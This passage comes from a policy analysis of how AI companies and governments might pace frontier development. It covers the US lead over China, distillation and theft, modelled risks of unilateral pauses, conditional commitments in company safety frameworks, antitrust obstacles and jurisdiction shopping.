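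How much of China's position depends on American work is harder to establish. The best-known estimate, as described by ChinaTalk, comes from the think tank IFP. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates from published experiments, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, that distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months closely match the lead that Epoch observes.

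The agreement is encouraging, but the first step is uncertain. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's conversion rate gives about 11 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But Khan has co-written policy work for IFP, so his estimate may not be independent.

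ChinaTalk suspects that IFP's figure of 6.5 months is too low, because distillation is only one way to benefit from being second. It calls the broader advantage "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A Chinese company can adopt efficiency techniques that American companies have already proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training datasets for much less. Its researchers also pick up ideas from American blog posts and from leaks at parties in San Francisco.

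IFP's 13 months is how far behind China would be if both countries continued at full speed and China could not distil, not how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped. For that catch-up time, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year. The AI Futures Project presents both that estimate and its range of four to eight months for the US lead as judgements, and shows no calculation.

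Gan's formula offers a rough check on that judgement. Under the square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do its own research at a quarter of the leader's pace. To keep up, it must get the other three quarters from diffusion, so u is 3. A lead of 6.5 months then gives a catch-up time of 12 months. The catch-up time falls to 11 months if the leader has only ten times the follower's compute, and to nine and a half with the fivefold advantage that the AI Futures Project assumes in another post. A year is a reasonable central figure if the square-root rule holds, though correcting the errors in these inputs would mostly shorten it.

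The same check raises the overtaking threshold. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, doing its own research at a quarter of the leader's pace, would pass any leader that spent less than about 3% of its compute on capability research. That share is still small, but it is more than three times Gan's figure.

### Restricting research or delaying releases

How fast the lead shrinks also depends on what the limit restricts. ChinaTalk compares rules that restrict the inputs and methods of research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work, with rules that let companies develop models as fast as they like but delay their release to allow more time for safety tests.

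According to ChinaTalk, the United States would lose a good part of its lead under input restrictions, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so a company that gives up half its research compute loses much less than half its progress. Slower American progress also gives China less to copy.

Release delays should preserve the lead better, and might even widen it. Suppose that Chinese developers can copy only public models, that they are six months behind, and that American companies start holding back every new model for an extra six months. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the Chinese developers have no new models to copy for half a year and come within about two months of the best public one. The American companies have meanwhile advanced six months in private, so the true lead has grown to almost eight months.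 Once releases resume at their old pace, the Chinese developers fall back to six months behind the public models and are twelve months behind the private ones.

During those first six months, however, public rankings would show China almost level, so pressure to abandon the delay would be greatest while the true lead was growing. A delay also gives spies more time to steal each model before its release, and stolen models would invalidate the calculation.

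A more basic objection is that a release delay hardly limits succession, because it does not apply to models kept in-house. ChinaTalk itself does not count it as pacing. The public would also learn of each new model later than it does now. A release delay therefore protects the national lead best but does the least about the danger that prompted the call for a limit.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule on older models has the reverse problem, because it stops a company from using its newest model in its own research but lets the company sell it. A Chinese developer that got access could use the newest American model for research while the company that built it had to use an older one. ChinaTalk suggests combining input restrictions with release delays, which would prevent this. It expects American companies to lose some revenue from these measures, though not necessarily to Chinese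 competitors.

### What could shorten the year

The 12-month catch-up time assumes the follower does little research of its own, which will not stay true if China gets more chips. Gan keeps the lead at six months and replaces some of the diffusion from the leader with the follower's own research. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, less than the six-month lead, because its compute keeps growing after the leader stops.

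China is far behind the United States in AI compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. It expects the gap to stay the same size. Much of China's compute also comes from abroad. Nearly a quarter is accessed remotely and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

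Foreign chips can therefore shorten or lengthen the catch-up time, depending on whether Washington can cut them off. Since November 2026, a US rule has required licences for renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas access, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

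But such pressure may also speed up China's move to chips made by Huawei and others, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* notes that the shift would then be harder to reverse. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the consultant Paul Triolo expects 2027 to be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Anyone planning an American halt today therefore has to guess how well that hardware will perform.

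Theft could shorten the year even more abruptly. In Gan's equation, copying closes a steady fraction of the gap each month, but a spy who steals the leader's best model closes nearly all of it in a day. If the leader then halted, it would be overtaken almost at once. The AI Futures Project concedes that American companies are far from able to keep out a major state's intelligence service, and uses this to argue for slowing down. If companies race to superhuman AI with weak security, China may have it almost immediately afterwards. If they slow down and spend the time on security, there is less to steal in the meantime, and their lead at the most dangerous stage might end up larger. The argument depends on that security work, because a slowdown without it would just give thieves more time.

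A further objection is that China's progress owes less to copying than American companies claim. Moonshot attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's accusations about three Chinese developers' use of Claude and judged the likely impact of that use to be very mixed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. Its policy essay on American leadership claims that Chinese developers come close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, and this claim supports the restrictions Anthropic wants.

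However, some evidence suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does help developers catch up. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That shows how well distillation works on small models, but not how much it adds at the frontier. More relevantly, The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, though the source was anonymous and Z.ai did not respond. Even if the report is right, a developer that did not depend on the outputs of American models would not have had this delay.

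Chinese developers' past reliance on copying may not predict well what they would do with nothing left to copy. Epoch AI lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: innovate faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could take the company past the frontier. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can innovate faster than richer ones, because richer companies can run more experiments. But China has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours.

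Some Chinese executives already want to stop imitating. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling outside models. According to a paraphrase quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said distillation could close the gap but would hardly ever lead to overtaking. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. An American halt would push every other Chinese developer in the same direction. Gan's model leaves this out, because in it the follower's own research does not respond to the leader. If that research doubled, the year would shrink to about eight months.

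The AI Futures Project thinks China might respond by slowing down too, because China also wants AI development to be safe, and adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. The option to speed up again makes a unilateral halt less risky than it first appears, but the government would have to notice the threat in time. A government that measured China's progress only by public releases would notice late if Chinese companies began to keep their best models to themselves.

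### What a twelve-month pause would buy

Gan adds a foreign follower to the takeoff scenario from his domestic model, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and then resumes at full speed, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months.

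A country acting alone therefore seems able to get almost all of the benefit of a one-year agreement. This result depends on two conditions, neither of which can safely be assumed.

The risk depends partly on how the leader uses the pause. Gan assumes it moves all of its capability research compute into safety research. By his formula, this more than doubles the rate of learning, and a year at that rate cuts the danger of the leader's later models to about 11% of what it would have been, compared with 36% at the usual rate. If the leader instead gives all its compute to customers during the pause, as in the simplest halt that the AI Futures Project proposed, the global risk is still 71%.

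The other condition is that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff. Gan describes this as an assumption of the baseline model, not a result. The first country to finish might, for example, use its AI to prevent a catastrophe anywhere else. It would then have to be able and willing to intervene in a rival's AI programme without starting a different catastrophe.

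Without that assumption, the follower continues its own dangerous takeoff after the leader has finished. The risk is then 99% if both race and 94% if the leader pauses for a year, so the pause reduces it very little. The follower's safety research matters much more in this case. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, a unilateral pause would leave a risk of 62%. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A country that pauses alone has a strong reason to publish its safety findings, even if it hides everything else from its rival.

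The pause also uses up the whole lead, since the follower catches up in the twelfth month. If the follower caught up in nine months instead, a leader that kept to its plan would spend the last three behind. The 29% also depends on a fast takeoff. When Gan assumes that takeoff at full speed takes 36 months, the best unilateral pause begins in month 15 and leaves a risk of 49%, compared with 87% for racing. A pause by both countries could last much longer than a year, but each would need assurance that the other was pausing.

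### When a domestic rule raises the global risk

A government might prefer a lasting rule to a single pause. Gan finds that some rules make the leader's own companies safer but make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe under several policies. The middle columns show which country's AI would cause it, and they do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

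| Leader's policy | Global risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
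| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

With no foreign rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68%. Both limits slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when models are most capable and the monthly risk is highest. If a rival is racing, this is the worst time to slow down, because the follower nearly catches up while the leader is delayed, and for a while two countries are operating highly dangerous systems instead of one.

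Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so less of it falls at the dangerous end, but the leader can still cut capability research too much. If it keeps its usual safety effort and cuts capability research to 0.85% of compute, about the least that preserves its lead, the global risk is 72%, mostly from the follower. With the same safety effort, the best fixed share is 2.5%, which gives a risk of 57%.

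These results reverse the AI Futures Project's ranking of its own proposals. It argues for the risk ceiling on the grounds that delay is worth most late in the takeoff, which holds for a leader with no close rival. The project partly anticipates the problem. It acknowledges that time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can easily steal or distil a model, and it would relax the ceiling if China accelerated. The ceiling in Gan's table stays fixed whatever the follower does, so his 97% is not a forecast for one that the government adjusts.

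The last column also shows how much the reversal depends on what happens after the first arrival. If the follower's danger continues after that point regardless, delaying the leader does not prolong it. The ceiling then leaves the global risk at 99%, the same as in a race, and the rule on older models lowers it slightly to 97%. The compute shares still reduce it more, to 86%, because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to do its own safety research.

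## Promises to slow that depend on what rivals do

A developer risks less by slowing down if its promise lapses once a rival exploits it. Such a conditional commitment has four parts: a trigger, the conduct the developer promises if the trigger occurs, a judge who decides whether it has occurred, and an exit. One weak part can make the others worthless. For example, if a company promises to halt for a year but alone decides whether the conditions for halting hold, its rivals have little to rely on.

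A developer's promise to slow can depend on its rivals in several ways. Under a lead condition, the developer slows only while it is clearly ahead. Under a reciprocal promise, it slows if named rivals also slow. Under a matching promise, it copies its rival, whether the rival slows down or speeds up.

A developer can adopt a lead condition without anyone else's consent, but the condition works only while the lead lasts. Reciprocal promises protect each developer from being left behind, but nothing happens if they all wait for someone else to begin. A promise to match whatever a rival does can end the waiting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers got 3 each if both slowed and 2 each if both raced. A developer that is certain its rival will match it can get only 3 or 2, so it slows. The rival then has to keep its promise, even though it would get 4 instead of 3 by breaking it.

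### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to contain a promise that did not depend on the company having a lead over its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, according to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by an insider who had pushed for the change.

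In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, commits the company to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

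A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress, to two years' progress in one, that probably results from automated research. If more compute and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective over a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it added that automation does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore do much of a company's research without triggering the promise.

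Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Even if that acceleration amounts to a doubling, Anthropic's promise to slow is binding only if the company also has a clear lead.

Anthropic had no clear evidence of a lead in September 2026. Epoch AI's index of general capability put the top two developers at 167 and 165 that month. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so the runner-up was less than two months behind. The index leaves out in-house models, and Anthropic cannot see its rivals' in-house models either, which makes clear evidence of a lead even harder to get.

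The condition may rarely constrain developers in future. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a leader that delayed under this clause would usually be free to resume within a few months, or somewhat later if its closest rival had depended on copying it.

Anthropic may also proceed when it does not know whether a rival is close, because it has to slow down only when it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. A company could instead promise to slow down unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close. It would then slow down when it was unsure, but it would sometimes lose ground to a rival it had failed to notice.

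The appendix also contains a reciprocal promise, which applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then do at least as much as those competitors to reduce risk, and will delay its own models until it can do so.

These two promises apply only when Anthropic has no close competitor or when all its close competitors are careful. Neither applies in the situation people worry about most, in which at least one close competitor, whether in the United States or China, is careless or too secretive for Anthropic to know whether it is careful.

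Anthropic decides for itself whether the triggers have been met, and admits that it will often lack the information to do so with confidence. Outside experts review its risk reports, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but neither is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic is ahead. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down relying on the old version might get no warning.

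In an April note on the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is of little use to a rival deciding whether to slow down too, because the rival needs to know what Anthropic must do.

### Following rivals up or down

Most promises in company frameworks to match competitors concern safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it is much better and Anthropic could introduce it at no greater cost. It does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime.

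The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. Google presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

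OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rivals limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If two companies followed this rule, neither could undercut the other, though a third company without it could still lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. None of these clauses limits how often a company may replace its best model. They affect pace only indirectly, since a company that needs fewer safeguards can usually release a model sooner.

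OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a much more radical promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

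A leader with such a promise from its closest rival could slow down without that rival trying to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to help. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 167 points, so the company had no obvious front-runner to assist.

Gan models a case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Speed would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the market, and each lab would bear the full danger that its research added. In his calibration, the labs then slow to the same 0.06% of compute as under a common rule, without promising anything about pace. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

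### A pledge that starts with the last signature

Three labs could sign an assurance contract in which each pledges to wait at least 12 months between one frontier model and the next, but none has to slow down until all three have signed.

Suppose the interval delays each lab's takeoff by 12 months, which in Gan's baseline means using 7.7% of compute for capability research instead of 50%. His formulas then give the payoffs below, scaled so that a lab's expected payoff is 100 when all three race.

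| What the other two labs do | This lab keeps the interval | This lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 206 | 219 |
| One keeps it, one races | 134 | 144 |
| Both race | 94 | 100 |

Without a contract, a lab that slows down first drops from 100 to 94 if nobody follows. Signing the contract avoids this risk, because a lab stays at 100 if its rivals refuse to sign. The contract also removes the reward for holding out, because it needs all three signatures and a lab that refuses stays at 100. If two signatures were enough to start the interval, the third lab could refuse and get 219 instead of 206.

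Once the interval has begun, however, each lab can still get 219 by racing while the others wait. The contract coordinates the start of the interval but doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. It would be enough if a lab gained nothing by racing alone, as in an assurance game. Here, a lab gains 13 points by doing so, and something has to outweigh that gain.

A fine could deter cheating if the labs could not easily escape it. If a cheating lab had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 26 points. The other two labs leaving the agreement could also work as a penalty. If they went back to racing as soon as they noticed, the cheating lab's payoff would fall to 100 points, and a chance of detection above about one in nine would be enough to deter it. But they would need to notice almost at once, because a lab that cheats for six months before anyone responds keeps most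 of the head start it gained.

The temptation is only 13 points because the assumed danger is so great. By the same formulas, a lab that believed there was no danger would gain 37% by cheating, compared with about 6% in the table. Such a lab would have no honest reason to sign, since waiting would only delay its profits, but it might sign just to slow the others down.

### Three steps and a matching pledge

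Amodei's September essay proposes three steps towards pacing frontier AI development. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, permanent access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

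Of these, only coordination would limit the pace of AI development. The evaluators would work alongside a company's staff, as some bank supervisors do at banks, and check whether the company does what it claims. They would make a limit easier to enforce once one existed.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down. Anthropic promised only to give evaluators access, and did so without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same".

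Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", referring to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would leave companies free to build successors and use them internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that Musk did not endorse Amodei's full plan.

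Altman's quick reply suggests that rivals will match a promise when it slows them only a little. Even this promise has been hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published in November, proposes legislation based on five principles. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators would give outsiders more information. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a broader principle of pacing the frontier would restrict how fast companies develop AI.

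This time Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its work on security and alignment has not progressed enough by January. An extension therefore depends on the company's own readiness, whatever its rivals do. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

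Anthropic's other step comes closest to a succession limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. This is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. A company that completes a model every three months would lose two weeks' use of each one for successor research. If it completed a model every day, its researchers would do that work with a model about fourteen generations behind the newest.

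Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

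It is still unclear what Anthropic would do if everyone else agreed to stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover this, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, rivals and governments would know that a reciprocal promise was worth negotiating, though his answer would not bind Anthropic.

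### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. All six companies signed on the same day, so none had to go first. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

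Gan argues that audits leave the incentive to race unchanged because they do not alter what a lab gains by arriving early. The three labs in his model therefore still use half their compute for capability research.

Audits might still push companies to do more safety work, but racing would undo part of the benefit. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, Gan's racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, or to about 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on pace. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the gain.

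These figures cover only the effect of audits on safety work. Gan does not model what auditors might find or how a company would respond to an alarming finding. Congress could make the accord's audits compulsory, a possibility the signatories mention, but each company would still choose its own speed.

### Why companies cannot simply agree on a pace

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop better products more slowly may well be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Concern for safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected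 the argument because the law does not let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so this prohibition does not apply to it. A conditional promise is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had described on a call with investors how it would price if its only rival did not pursue Valassis's customers. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A chief executive who announces that his company will slow down if two named competitors do the same might face a similar accusation.

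Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because the signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks this supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But his model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

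There are also reasons to distrust companies that want to set the pace for their own industry. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit that kept the companies in their current order would benefit whichever company was ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that frontier companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers (quoted by Freedom Bunker).

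The usual reply is that the government can mandate or authorise a limit. A company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors, and companies may lawfully lobby for such a statute together. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, the route Samuel Hammond prefers. The Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under an approved agreement, but the Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

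Allowing labs to agree to slow down would not be enough, because a lab would gain as much by cheating on an authorised agreement as on any other. The government would also have to penalise cheating, and a mandate could include penalties from the start.

Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to develop voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That seems workable for audits and safety tests. It is much harder for the pace of development, because an agreement among the companies on pace would carry the greatest antitrust risk and, in Gan's model, each company would gain by breaking it.

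## Moving development to places the limit does not reach

A government can impose a limit that companies may not agree to among themselves, but the limit covers only the places, companies, sales or equipment that the law names. A developer may avoid it by training models abroad, moving its corporate seat or keeping a product out of a strict market, a practice known as jurisdiction shopping. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the move takes and how long the developer expects the limit to last.

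### What a limit can attach to

| The limit attaches to | How a developer could fall outside it | What would bring it back in |
|---|---|---|
| The place of training | Train on a cluster abroad while the staff stay at home | Cover all training that people at home order or direct |
| The developer's seat | Move the headquarters, or train through a foreign affiliate | Look to the ultimate parent company and its owners |
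| The place of sale | Sell an older model there, or use the new one only in-house | Let developers sell there only if they keep the limit everywhere |
| The origin of the chips | Use chips that owe nothing to the country's technology | Bring in the other countries that make chips and chipmaking tools |

A limit based only on where a model is trained is weak, because researchers in San Francisco can remotely run experiments on a cluster in Abu Dhabi. A limit based on where a model is sold is harder to avoid for a company that wants customers there. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach, applying to developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. But a rule on sales, like a delay on releases, does not cover successors that a developer keeps in-house.

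American states have used several of these connections. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a company that trained in Texas and served New Yorkers would still have had to comply. The act takes effect in January 2027. California's SB 53 also covers in-house models and requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals commented. New York requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a company active in both states cannot escape the shorter deadline by moving from one to the other. Neither law caps the pace of succession, and Illinois's SB 315 doesn't either.

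A rule can also combine connections. The US rule of November 2026 on renting compute to Chinese companies depends on both the chip and the customer's ultimate parent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), even chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts serving such a customer. A succession limit could cover American developers' foreign clusters in the same way. Current export rules do almost the opposite. They require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, but exempt qualifying users with American headquarters, whose transactions need only be reported, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

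### What each way out costs

Building data centres abroad is slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes an average of about 22 months from announcement to first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. It allows another year for the site to reach full power. The estimates exclude the earliest planning and land permits, and the team has only moderate-to-low confidence in the estimates for countries other than the United States.

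A frontier developer would also need a bigger site. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was already running more than 200 megawatts of AI chips in December 2025. Power equipment for such a site is scarce. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and one of the biggest manufacturers is sold out through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years on average in North America. If several developers tried to move at once, they would compete for the same equipment.

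Money is less of an obstacle. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so the choice of country changes the total fairly little. In the model used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than an American one before counting the war with Iran, and 7.8% (about $800 million) less if the war drags on. By comparison, a one-year delay to an American site costs about $550 million. A developer could easily accept losses of this size if the new site let it build successors that its rivals could not.

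Renting avoids the construction time. At the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, so renting one would cost something like $2.4 billion a year. Finding a site to rent is the harder problem. In 2025 about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China. All other countries combined had roughly a tenth, and other customers already use much of that. One American developer might outbid them for enough chips to continue its research, but three or four probably couldn't do so at the same time.

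A developer could keep serving customers from its American data centres and move only its research abroad. This would be especially attractive under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, because the company could meet the required percentages at home and ignore them abroad unless the regulator counted its compute worldwide.

Moving the legal entity may take only months of paperwork, but it leaves the chips, customers and most of the staff where they were. Lawmakers can also disregard such a move. For tax purposes, the United States generally treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it and it does little business in its new country. Moving the researchers would be more disruptive, since some would refuse to go, and it becomes necessary only if the limit covers work abroad that people direct from the home country.

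A developer can withhold a product from a strict market without any preparation, but it loses the revenue from that market for as long as it does so. Withholding avoids a limit only if the limit applies to sales. If the limit bans building a successor, a company is still bound by it even if it promises not to sell the successor.

### Whether moving is worth it

Consider a developer that would produce a new generation every six months if left alone, the slower end of Hammond's estimate, and a limit that allows one a year. If the developer moves its research out of reach, it gains one extra generation for every year that the limit still has to run. With a limit that lasts L months and a move that takes D months, the gain is

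(L − D) / 12 generations,

or nothing if the move takes longer than the limit lasts. The table uses the 22 months for a new site in the UAE and assumes that a company could arrange and start using rented capacity in three months.

| Life of the limit | Extra generations from building abroad | Extra generations from renting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 2.75 |
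| 5 years | 3.2 | 4.75 |

Building abroad gains a developer nothing under a one-year limit, because the limit ends before the first chips run. A two-year limit leaves only two months to use a partly finished site. The table overstates the gain from building, since a site that needs 34 months to reach full power would add little capacity until late in a three-year limit. If a developer could complete a generation every three months, every gain in the table would triple, but building abroad under a one-year limit would still gain nothing.

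A developer that can rent capacity abroad has a reason to leave even when the limit is short. A government that wants a one-year limit therefore needs to cover foreign capacity that its developers can already use, but it need not worry much about new construction abroad.

Developers have more reason to build abroad the longer they expect a limit to last. Under Gan's 69-month common rule, a developer that began building in the UAE on the first day could use its new site for almost four years before the rule expired. A one-year limit that everyone expects Congress to renew may therefore have the same effect as a permanent one.

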